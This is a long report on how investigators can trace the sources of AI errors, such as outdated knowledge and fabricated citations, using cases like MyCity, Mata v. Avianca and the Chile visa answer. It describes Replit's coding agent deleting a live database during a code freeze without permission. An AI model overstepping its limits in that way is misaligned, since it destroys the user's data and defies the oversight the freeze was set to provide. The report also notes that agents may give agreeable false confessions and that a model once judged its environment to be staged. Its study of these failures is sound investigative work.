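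In this case, an investigator can identify the false belief and when the software held it. The software misjudged what was in the road and where that object was heading, which makes this a misjudged environment state. But the investigators also found that the design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, which looks like missing knowledge. The classification is ambiguous despite excellent evidence because the two categories overlap.

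The record also shows when false belief no longer explains what happened. During the last second, the software had enough information to brake, but its design prevented it from braking. The safety driver was looking at a phone, and the board named this distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety practices as a contributing factor.

Because so much information about the crash was public, Macrae (2022), as summarised by Richards and colleagues, could use official and media reports to identify 24 sources of risk, ranging from the technology to the organisation's culture. Richards and colleagues stress that this much public information is unusual. Regulators investigated the crash and published technical details because it was a transport accident, but most incidents in the AI Incident Database have no such report.

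Even with the same access, investigators would learn less about a language model. Uber's software stored its beliefs as data, with a category and a predicted path for each object. A language model's log has no equivalent entry for "this folder is a copy", so investigators would still have to infer the belief from what the model wrote and did.

### How far each type of record can go

Based on these cases, the table grades each type of record by the strongest label it can usually support. The grades are rough judgements about typical records, and an unusually thorough news report can be better than a vague post-mortem.

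| Type of record | Missing or outdated knowledge | Fabricated content | Misread intent | Misjudged environment state | Miscalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report | Potential | Potential | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Court paper | Potential | Known | Potential | Potential | Neither |
| User-posted transcript | Potential | Potential | Known, if complete | Potential | Neither |
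| Company post-mortem | Known | Known | Known | Known | Potential |
| Official investigation | Known | Known | Known | Known | Known, if it tests many cases |

Fabricated content is easiest to trace in court cases, because courts often ask directly about its source. A judge can look for a cited case, find that it does not exist, and ask the lawyer where it came from. A journalist can also discover that the case does not exist, but may not learn whether the AI invented it or copied it from a false web page.

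Transcripts that users post are most useful for diagnosing misread intent because they contain the request. But users can crop them, and the transcripts usually leave out the system prompt, which may have contained instructions for interpreting the request in a particular way. They also show only the parts of the environment that the agent looked at. If the photographer's assistant never listed the files in the second folder, its transcript contains no evidence of what was inside.

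People who write post-mortems can see the logs, so they can usually locate a failure more precisely than news reports can. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) collected 150 incidents with documented root causes, including 97 from the public post-mortems and issue trackers of open-source projects. These records were detailed enough to identify the part of the system where each failure began, such as document retrieval (38 incidents), the model's text generation (31) or its tools (29). However, the collection left out incidents without a root cause analysis, so it can't show how often companies find a cause. The part that failed is also not the same as the source of the error. For example, bad retrieval might give a model an outdated page, or give it nothing and leave it to invent an answer.

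Companies also choose what to publish, and they have little incentive to reveal their own mistakes. Sometimes they are unsure what caused a failure. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI had full access to its own system but wrote only that a combination of changes "may have played a part".

The last column is nearly empty because an account of a single incident cannot show that a chatbot's confidence was miscalibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated chatbot should be wrong one time in ten when it is 90% sure.

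### Why an agent's apology is weak evidence

Many posted transcripts end with an apology from the agent, which readers may mistake for a confession. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database. Wang and colleagues quote a message it wrote afterwards: "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze."

A log can confirm the deletion and the freeze, but the agent's apology doesn't show why it acted, because the same apology would fit several explanations. The agent may have mistaken the live database for a test copy, or thought the freeze did not cover this command. It may also have understood that the deletion was forbidden and gone ahead, in which case it had no false belief about permission.

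A language model writes an apology by continuing a text that already includes the deletion, the instruction the agent broke, and probably an angry message. If someone gave the transcript to a different model and asked it why it had done this, it might well write a similar apology for something it never did. Training on user feedback can also reward agreeable replies over accurate ones, so an agent asked "Why did you ignore the freeze?" is likely to accept that it ignored the freeze.

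Ezell and colleagues warn that even the reasoning a model writes before it acts may not match what produced the action. An explanation it writes afterwards deserves even less trust, but it can be a useful lead. If an agent writes that it saw an empty table and assumed there was nothing to lose, the investigator can check the log for a query that returned an empty table.

### What the reporting rules ask about causes

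Reporting laws could give regulators better evidence than the public has. The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, to report serious incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's reporting template includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves the definitive root cause to a final report. That delay makes sense because the deadlines for high-risk systems range from 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. But open questions with little guidance may produce answers such as "the model hallucinated", which would fit at least four of the five sources of false belief.

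The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. Its third draft asked signatories to report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". It also asked for a root cause analysis covering the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them. Ezell and colleagues objected that the EU had not explained how to do such an analysis or what information to base it on.

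California's SB 53 covers only the developers of the most advanced models, and only "critical safety incidents" such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law requires the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies, but not a root cause. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition of an incident. Neither law would cover Moffatt's refund or the photographer's pictures.

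The OECD's reporting framework has the most detailed questions about causes, but it is not a law. Its questions cover whether the AI was the direct cause or a contributing factor, whether people misused it, relied on it too much or made a mistake, and whether the failure lay in the data, the model or the wider system. The questions about misuse and human error would help an investigator decide whether there is a false belief to trace. The rest are about where the fault lay, so a failure recorded under "model" could mean that the system invented a fact or that it misread a request.

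Little of this will reach the public. Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU authorities have no general duty to publish the reports or collect them in one place. The California and New York laws do not require individual reports to be published either. California will publish annual summaries from 2027, but the data will be anonymised and combined, so the summaries may help people count incidents but will not help them diagnose a particular one.

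### How long the logs last

Even a regulator can only examine logs that still exist. In 2025 Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to keep no data unless the law required it. An assistant's honest mistake on an ordinary job usually involves no policy violation, so the logs would be kept for the shorter period or not at all.

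Moffatt emailed Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's reply 86 days after the conversation. Under a 30-day retention rule, the company's copy could have been deleted by then, leaving the customer with the only record. Delays like this may be common, because automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

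Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep complete logs for a standard period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. For agents that do risky work, such as handling someone's money, they suggest a longer period from the start. But the logs contain private information, and keeping them longer gives thieves more to steal.

Longer retention would also help with some sources more than others. Evidence of outdated knowledge often survives without the company's help, because archives may keep old versions of public web pages, but evidence about the environment can vanish in seconds. For the photographer, a complete transcript might be less useful than a copy of the two folders from eleven o'clock, which the assistant would have had to save before deleting anything.

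## Missing or outdated knowledge

An investigator outside the company can often check for missing or outdated knowledge, because many of the facts involved are public and dated. For example, anyone can look up when a minimum wage rose. It takes more work to find out how the old figure got into an answer. The new figure may never have been in the training data, or the wage may have risen after training ended. The system may have retrieved an old document, or the model may have given the figure it learned in training despite having a current document.

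### Gaps in what the model learned

Developers can only train a model on text they can collect, which usually excludes a firm's internal refund rules and a village council's unpublished decisions. Other facts are in the data but appear so rarely that the model doesn't learn them reliably.

Facts also change after training ends. Most developers state a knowledge cutoff, the date after which they added no new training data, but it is only a rough guide. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated cutoff, and that some developers give no cutoff. The release date is a safer upper limit, although a later system prompt can supply newer facts. Asking the model for its cutoff doesn't help much. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), a model may give a cutoff that is too early and still invent events from long after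 its training. Several models had more than one partial cutoff, possibly because their developers added data at different stages of training.

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone et al., 2024) distinguishes a model's reported cutoff from its effective cutoff, estimated by testing the model on successive versions of the same material. The two often differ drastically, and the effective cutoff varies between sources within one model. A model could therefore be up to date on tax law and three years behind on visas.

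A model's knowledge of the last months before its training cutoff is usually limited. If a rule changes three weeks before a developer stops collecting text, few news stories, guides and forum answers will describe the new rule. Pages about the old rule may have accumulated for ten years, and most are still online. The old version therefore appears far more often in the training text, and a model trained to predict that text tends to repeat it.

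*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested 12 models on cases where official medical advice had reversed. All 12 had perfect or near-perfect scores on reversals that happened years before their training. On recent reversals, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 76% and Claude Opus 4.5's to 87%, while two small open models scored just over 60%. The two sets contained different questions, so the recent ones may also have been harder.

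### Old documents and ignored documents

Many systems also use information from outside their training. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the web or a store of documents and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. The added text can correct outdated knowledge or mislead a model that would otherwise have been right.

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges deferred to federal agencies. The researchers asked each question without documents, then again with one genuine but outdated document. Their main measure counts only the questions that a model first answered correctly:

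poisoning rate = answers that became wrong with the old document ÷ answers that were right without it

With no instruction to trust the document, the rate was 30% for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model. When the prompt told the models to follow the document over their own knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents, but a single old document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The Llama and Qwen models date from 2024, so their rates may not hold for current models. Still, GPT-5.5's result gives little reason to expect better knowledge to solve the problem.

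Models can also give an outdated answer even when they have been given a current document. Estimates of how often they do this vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a 2021 experiment, in which models kept their learned answer 47% of the time, with a later one in which models followed the supplied text 96% of the time. The earlier experiment swapped one name for another in an existing passage, while the later one used fluent passages written to support the new answer. *Three Regimes* attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. In another experiment, models given 50 to 100 passages relied on memorised answers less than 3.6% of the time.

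The models Ahmed and colleagues tested followed the up-to-date retrieved document in 97% to 100% of trials, but these documents were short and answered the question directly. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models still did worse whenever a task needed knowledge and the right answer contradicted what they had learned. An agent that read the current rule forty steps ago may also do worse than one that has just read it. But for simple factual questions, an investigator should suspect an old document before suspecting that the model ignored a new one.

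### Signs of outdated knowledge

The best sign of missing or outdated knowledge is that the false claim used to be true, or is true somewhere else. This is stronger evidence when the claim is specific. If a tax assistant gives a threshold of 12,340 and that was last year's exact figure, coincidence is very unlikely. If a chatbot wrongly answers "no visa needed" and that used to be the rule, the match is weaker evidence, because a guess would have produced the same answer about half the time.

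Another sign is that the system repeats the same false claim when asked the question again. A model that learned an old rule should keep giving it, whereas details that a model makes up tend to vary. This sign is weaker, since a model can make up the same thing twice, and a system with retrieval may find different pages on each attempt.

The false claim should also disappear when the model has the current fact. To test this, an investigator needs the model version, system prompt and settings from the incident, and should run each of these steps perhaps 20 times:

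1. Ask the original question with no documents.
2. Ask it with the documents that the system retrieved during the incident.
3. Ask it with a current source that states the fact and when it took effect, in place of any old document.
4. As a control, ask it with a current document of similar length about something else.

If the control also changes the answer, then adding any text changes it, and step 3 proves little. Otherwise, the results point to a route:

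| No documents | Documents from the incident | Current fact supplied | Likely route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong, with nothing relevant among them | Right | Never learned, or changed after training |
| Right | Wrong, with an old document among them | Right | Outdated document |
| Wrong | Wrong, although the current document was there | Wrong | Model kept to what it had learned |

An investigator can distinguish a fact the model never learned from one that has since changed by asking the model what the rule was two years earlier. If it gives the correct old rule, it has probably missed the change. Sometimes the model answers wrongly both without documents and with an outdated one, so correcting only its knowledge or only the document would leave the error in place.

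*ReCon* (2026), a method for training models to handle conflicting documents, also first asks the model each question without documents. If the model answers incorrectly, ReCon gives it one supporting document and up to three conflicting ones. Investigators could use this second step too, because a real document store often holds several old versions of a rule alongside the current one.

Success in step 3 shows that the missing fact mattered, but it doesn't rule out fabrication. A model that invented a number because it lacked the real figure would also correct itself once given it. To rule out fabrication, the investigator has to find the old rule or document that the original wrong answer matches.

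### MyCity and New York's business rules

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot on its MyCity website to give business owners information from more than 2,000 city web pages (New York City, 2023). In March 2024, the news outlets The Markup and THE CITY found that the chatbot was giving advice that would lead businesses to break the law. The errors probably had different sources, though they looked alike in the headlines.

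The chatbot's answer about the minimum wage is the clearest case of outdated knowledge. Allen (2024), in *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*, reported for Reuters that in April 2024 the chatbot gave the figure as $15 an hour. The city's minimum wage had risen to $16 at the start of that year, so the answer was correct when the chatbot launched and became false about three months later. Since $15 was the previous minimum wage, the model probably didn't invent it. The figure could have come from the model's training or from a city page that nobody had updated.

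The chatbot also told owners that they could refuse cash, although the city council had banned this in 2020. The ban came more than three years before the chatbot's launch, so a training cutoff is a poor explanation. Shops can legally refuse cash in much of the United States, and text about the rest of the country may have outweighed text about New York. The search may also have missed the relevant page. The label "Missing or outdated knowledge: potential" seems right for this error, though I am less confident in it than in the label for the wage error.

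In the answer about tips, the visible error is a bad inference, which does not fit well into any of the five categories. Futurism's *Fight City Hall* quotes the chatbot correctly stating that employers must report their workers' tips. The chatbot then concluded that employers could "therefore" keep some of the money, which does not follow. The pages it retrieved may also have lacked the ban on taking tips.

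After the first reports, the city added a warning to the chatbot's page against using its answers as professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) says that when reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. The warning was only days old, so it was very unlikely to be in the training data, and apparently nobody had put it in the prompt.

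A tenants' lawyer asked the chatbot whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if a landlord failed to make repairs, and it said no. Reporters at The Markup asked twice more in the same words and got two drastically different responses. The variation could mean that the chatbot had no stable outdated belief, or that the city was changing the chatbot at the time, as The Markup suspected. Repeating a question on a live product can't show which explanation is right.

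Neither the city nor Microsoft, whose software the MyCity chatbot ran on, explained the errors when Reuters asked. Reporters and readers found most of the errors by testing, so MyCity is better evidence about false beliefs than about harm. The city recorded only 16 questions or complaints about its whole business site in 2024, which fits the suspicion that people rarely report an answer that is merely out of date.

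### A visa rule that changed twice

In a case from March 2025, Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, asked ChatGPT whether he needed a visa for Chile, and it told him he didn't. According to the OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025), he got stuck at an airport and missed a conference.

The claim was once true. The Embassy of Chile in Australia's *Reciprocity Fee* notice shows that Australians needed an electronic visa from 9 May 2020. Before that they could enter without one, and until December 2019 they paid a US$117 fee on arrival. ChatGPT came out more than two years after the rule changed, so training probably did not end too early. More likely, years of older travel advice outweighed the newer rule, which would be an example of an effective cutoff much earlier than the reported one.

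But the record can't confirm this, so the label has to stay "potential." A yes-or-no answer could match an earlier rule by chance, and neither the prompt nor the log is public. Pollard may not have mentioned his nationality, in which case ChatGPT could have given a rule that was correct for another nationality. Matt Thistlethwaite, an Australian minister, cited the case in DFAT's *Interview with Cameron Furlong, 2SER The Daily* (2026) and blamed online misinformation, but offered no evidence about this answer.

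Australian Frequent Flyer's *Chile Removes Visa Requirement for Australians* reports that Chile changed the rule again on 17 September 2025, dropping the visa with immediate effect. Anyone who checked ChatGPT's claim after that date would have found it correct, so an investigator has to test the claim against the rules on the day of the incident. The article also notes that Smartraveller, the Australian government's travel site, still displayed the old requirement. For a while, a system that retrieved the official advice would have given an outdated answer, while one that repeated what ChatGPT told Pollard would have been right.

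### The fish soup festival in Jurilovca

In September 2026, more than ten coaches of tourists arrived in the Romanian village of Jurilovca for a fish soup festival that was not taking place that year. Several visitors told the mayor, Eugen Ion, that ChatGPT had confirmed the festival. He asked ChatGPT too and got the same false answer. *Sute de oameni au ajuns în Jurilovca pentru un festival* (Tescan, 2026) quotes him as calling the answer hallucinated.

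Outdated knowledge is a reasonable guess, because the village had held the festival in earlier years and different people got the same false answer. Népszava's *Bekamuzott a ChatGPT egy halászléfesztivált Dobrudzsában, tömegek utaztak oda hiába* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that travel agencies had advertised the festival since early summer without asking the village, with dates ranging from late August to mid-September. If ChatGPT searched the web, it may have repeated these adverts. They had never been true, so they were not outdated, and ChatGPT would not have invented anything by repeating them. This case does not fit the five-way sort well, but the closest category is missing knowledge, because ChatGPT did not know that nobody was organising the festival.

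A log of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved would settle much of this. Public accounts differ even on the size of the crowd. Tescan's headline puts it in the hundreds, while the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania* (2026), a model-written summary of news articles, puts it in the thousands.

### How well the remedies work

Retrieval is the obvious remedy for a missing fact, and it works very well when the system finds a current document. But *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated information, found that outdated passages were riskier than no relevant passages at all. Models without relevant passages gave few correct answers but expressed suitable uncertainty, while models given outdated passages gave harmful answers more often.

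Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that instructing a model to trust its documents over its own knowledge usually does more harm than good. Developers may add this instruction because they worry that the model will ignore its documents, but the models tested already followed current documents almost every time. The instruction therefore had little room to help, and it roughly doubled the damage from outdated documents.

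Adding dates to documents helps only a little. For each of 50 reversals, Ahmed and colleagues showed each model the same old document twice, changing only the current date in the prompt. One date fell while the advice was still valid, and the other fell after it had lapsed. A model that used the dates properly would switch answers, but the dates alone produced only small changes.

The models did much better when the prompt also stated when the advice stopped applying. The larger Qwen model then switched correctly in all 50 cases. The larger Llama model switched correctly in 47 when the limit was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table, while smaller models improved less. With an end date, the model only has to compare dates, rather than work out from a publication date whether anything has replaced the document. But someone has to find and record that end date, and many organisations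 don't keep track of when their pages lapse. Models also sometimes recognised that a document might be out of date and followed it anyway, so a reasoning trace that mentions the problem doesn't show that the model avoided it.

Software can also try to filter out old documents before the model sees them. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking program that favoured recent documents, using sets of one current document and two outdated ones. The program cut poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The benefit was small without dates, and wrong dates could push the old documents to the top. Since old documents can overturn a third or more of correct answers, most of the problem remains.

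Removing or marking outdated documents addresses the cause more directly, but it takes continuing work. New York City's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022* lists that year's changes to the MyCity chatbot, including adjusted prompts and two newer models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, but lists no update to the chatbot's source documents. A newer model might have learned the $16 wage, but it would still have been exposed to any city page that gave $15. In January 2026 Mayor Zohran Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable", and The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) notes that the city had taken it down by 4 February.

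Telling the model today's date is easy, but it doesn't supply the fact that changed. It mainly helps the model recognise that its knowledge may be old and that it should search or warn the user. Because models can misjudge their own cutoffs, developers should probably state the cutoff as well. Ezell and colleagues describe a similar 2024 system prompt that told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to inform users of its cutoff when they asked about later events. A date alone can also mislead a model, as when one took the date 2026 as proof that its environment was staged.

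## Fabricated content

Fabricated content is something specific that a system produced with no source behind it. "Specific" means that an investigator could look it up, and "no source" means that neither the training data nor any document the system retrieved contained it. This definition is much narrower than "hallucination" as Li and colleagues use the word.

A search will usually separate fabrication from the errors that resemble it:

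| What the system wrote | What a search finds | Source of error |
|---|---|---|
| A court case with a name, date and page number | No such case, or a different case on that page | Fabricated content |
| A real ruling, presented as current law | A later ruling that overturned it | Missing or outdated knowledge |
| A quotation with a few words changed | Almost the same sentence in the source it names | None of the five; closest to a slip |
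| A false birth date | Older web pages with the same false date | Missing knowledge, though the fit is loose |

Fabrication often starts from missing knowledge, so the two are easy to confuse. A tax assistant that never learned this year's threshold has no false belief about it until it writes a number. If that number was never the threshold anywhere, the false belief began when the assistant made up the number.

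### A real case without the cited holding

The definition is harder to apply when the source exists but does not contain the claim. Will (2025), a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, dealt with several such citations in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc*. A man representing himself had filed a motion that Will suspected he had prepared with AI. The motion cited *Terramar* for the rule that the court has broad discretion over discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. *Terramar* is a real case, but it concerned a motion to dismiss, not discovery.

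The motion claimed that *Terramar* exists, that the court has this discretion, and that *Terramar* supports the point. Only the last claim is clearly false. The definition of fabricated content covers that claim if attributing a rule to a case counts as content. It should count, because a judge relies on the case supporting the rule as much as on the case existing.

A missing holding is weaker evidence of fabrication than a missing case. The AI could have retrieved *Terramar* and misread it, or repeated a mistake from someone else's brief. Without a log, the label should be "fabricated content: potential".

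The invented quotations in the same motion are better evidence. The motion attributed the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery" to another real case, *Deutsch*. Will searched a database of state and federal cases for those words and found them only in the motion itself. The man replied that he had paraphrased some of the quotations, but Will found that the cases did not support his points either.

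### Why models fabricate

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

One explanation for fabricated content starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to match the patterns of a huge body of text. Unlike spelling, birthdays don't follow patterns that a model can learn. Text about birthdays usually gives a date, so a model that matches the text well will also give one, even for a person it has never read about. That date is probably wrong, because only one of the 365 possible dates is right.

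Kalai and colleagues compare producing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is valid, using an even mix of valid statements and random errors for the judging task. They prove that a model's error rate at producing statements is at least about twice its error rate at judging them, with some correction terms. If nothing in the training data distinguishes a true birthday from a false one, the model will do badly at judging birthdays and therefore at producing them.

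For arbitrary facts like these, the result depends on how many of them appear only once in training:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training statements, and s is the share of them that answer a question answered nowhere else in the training data. E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how miscalibrated the model is. The bound holds with at least 99% probability.

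Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. Then s is 0.20, the term 2/364 subtracts about 0.005, and the term with N subtracts about 0.015. A calibrated model, with δ close to zero, would therefore give a false birthday at least 18% of the time when asked about the same mix of people. Kalai and colleagues round this to 20%, the same as the share of birthdays seen only once. The term with N is larger when there is less data, so with a million statements the same share guarantees an error rate of only about 8%.

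The bound depends on birthdays the model has seen once because their share indicates how often users will ask about people who never appeared in training. This kind of estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 birds in a survey are the only members of their species recorded so far, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. The theorem does not mean that the model gets the once-seen birthdays wrong.

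Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not include prompts or "I don't know" answers. Both versions describe a model straight after pretraining. Later training can teach it to answer "I don't know", although tests that reward guessing discourage this. Kalai and colleagues also note that a system could avoid these errors by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else. They treat errors copied from the training data as a separate problem, which supports excluding repeated human errors from the definition of fabrication.

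Court citations are probably much like birthdays, because a model can't work out a ruling's volume and page number from a pattern, and most rulings are discussed far less than the famous ones.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Cencerrado and colleagues, who predicted whether a model's answer would be correct using only its internal activity on the question. So a model may contain a usable signal that it lacks information about a person and still produce a date of birth for them. Such predictions show that the signal is present, but not whether it affects the model's output.

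*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) disputes that a gap in knowledge fully explains fabrication. At the first unsupported claim, a model's uncertainty about the next token (a word or part of a word) jumps, then halves within one token. The model then continues from text that includes the invented detail. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one, and the ratio was 1.71 in a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters.

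Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable because their accuracy declines more over the course of an answer. Their overall accuracy can still be higher. On one of the tests, the share of supported claims rose from 37% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% for the largest. It helps investigators to find the first invented detail in a long answer, because later ones may have followed from it.

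### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known fabrications are the court cases that ChatGPT invented in 2023 for a New York lawyer whose client, Roberto Mata, was suing the airline Avianca. Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases cited in Mata's brief. The judge ordered copies, and Mata's lawyers supplied excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith, and fined them and their firm $5,000 (Castel, 2023, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*).

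Castel's examination of one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, is a good model for testing whether something exists. The clerk of the court said to have issued the decision confirmed that it was not authentic. Its docket number and its place in the printed reports each belonged to a different case. *Varghese* also cited cases that did not exist, the kind of chain Chakrabarti describes. One of these, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, shared its name with a real Supreme Court decision that did not discuss the bankruptcy rule at issue.

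Finding a different case under the same docket number is stronger evidence that a citation was fabricated than finding nothing, because databases have gaps. Mata's lawyer told himself that a missing case might be unpublished. Investigators should also look for earlier copies of the false content, since the system may have repeated someone else's invention. Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order, so a model that cited *Varghese* today could be repeating what it learned from the order.

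An agent's activity log can often serve the same purpose as the court's records. If the photographer's assistant reports that a file-by-file comparison found no differences, the investigator can check whether the log contains such a comparison.

### Asking the question again

Another test is to ask the question again in perhaps 10 or 20 fresh conversations and see whether the names, dates and numbers change. Kalai's three birthdays are a simple example. Will tried something similar when she asked ChatGPT for a Delaware decision containing the invented *Deutsch* quotation, and it directed her to *Terramar* instead. The change is consistent with fabrication, but one attempt with a possibly different version of ChatGPT is weak evidence.

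Answers can differ in wording without differing in meaning, so counting distinct sentences would exaggerate the changes. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by grouping answers that mean the same thing. Two answers go into one group if each implies the other. The simplest version of the measure, which *HalluScan* (2026) also uses, is

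H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Semantic entropy is zero when every answer has the same meaning, and it rises as the answers spread across more groups.

Suppose an investigator asks a model ten times when a court decided a certain case. If it answers "2019" six times and "The court decided it in 2019" four times, all ten answers have the same meaning, so they form one group and the entropy H is 0. If four answers give 2019, three give 2008, two give 2011 and one gives 2014, the groups' shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and H is about 1.28. H is highest, at about 2.30, when all ten answers differ.

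Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks. They scored how well it ranked wrong answers above right ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect. It averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a measure that ignored meaning. But in one case, a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", and the software put the answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a fabrication.

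Varying answers also don't show why the model is uncertain. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that high semantic entropy cannot distinguish a gap in knowledge from other kinds of failure.

The bigger weakness is that a model can give the same false answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from what they aim to detect, and give training on common misconceptions as one cause. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected errors that four models repeated in all 15 extra samples. Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these, no better than guessing overall, but between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied. The low scores were almost guaranteed, because the errors were selected for being repeated. More worryingly, varying errors became rarer in larger models but consistent ones did not.

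Chakrabarti found a related weakness in long answers. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on fabrications that directly followed another fabrication than on the first in a run, so it is better to test the first invented detail than a later one.

Asking a different model can help detect consistent errors. Llama 3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a false answer. If two unrelated models give the same page number that looks invented, the investigator should search harder for a false source that both may have learned from.

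### Charlotin's database of court cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, collects court decisions about hallucinated material. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, counts more than 800 involving licensed lawyers.

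Each entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records the court, the date, who used AI, which tool they used (if known), what was wrong and how the court responded. The entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. An entry from Kansas in January 2026 lists three fabricated cases, two misrepresented ones and one overturned ruling, which Charlotin labels separately as outdated advice. These labels are much more useful for diagnosis than a single count of hallucinations because they separate invented cases from outdated ones.

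Fabricated case citations are unusually easy to diagnose from public papers. A citation gives an exact place to look, courts keep records of their decisions, opposing lawyers have a reason to check, and judges can ask where a case came from. Few other victims of fabrication have these advantages. Someone who receives an invented medical statistic may have no list of all real statistics to check it against, and no power to make anyone explain it.

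Court papers are less reliable evidence of whether an AI was responsible. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that the model was not explicitly identified in most incidents up to mid-December 2025. Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) combines suspected and confirmed cases.

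In *State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026, a lawyer admitted that two citations in her brief were fictitious but denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that section. The court did not determine where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that another tracker nevertheless listed generative AI as the system involved. Although the cases do not exist, the record supports no more than a "potential" role for AI in inventing them.

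The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. More careful checking before filing would produce the same decline, and we can't tell the two apart from the database because it only includes errors that reached a court. Recent totals may also rise as Charlotin finds more cases.

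### How well the remedies work

Checking whether a citation exists is easy and catches the most obvious fabrications. Hicks describes a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million in the CourtListener database and flags any it can't find. Some courts now explicitly require checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new rule requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

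For a fabrication to cause harm, someone also has to act on it. Mata's lawyer looked up *Varghese*, could not find it, and cited it anyway because he did not believe ChatGPT could invent a case.

An existence check also misses a real case that does not support the argument. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (Will, 2026), a Delaware law firm used AI to revise a brief, and the other side found false quotations in it. The firm's corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Will noted that it still cited *Perconti* for a principle about company managers' financial interests that the decision does not contain. Reading *Perconti* would have caught the error. The lawyer who signed the brief chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and he later had to pay $2,500 personally, as Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*.

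Having a model answer only from supplied sources seems to reduce fabrication but still leaves a good deal of it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which general-purpose models hallucinated in 58% to 88% of answers about US federal court cases. UNC Law Library, citing a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, gives a rate of 17% to 33% for legal research tools that use retrieval. These figures come from separate studies, which weakens the comparison, and they may not apply to current models.

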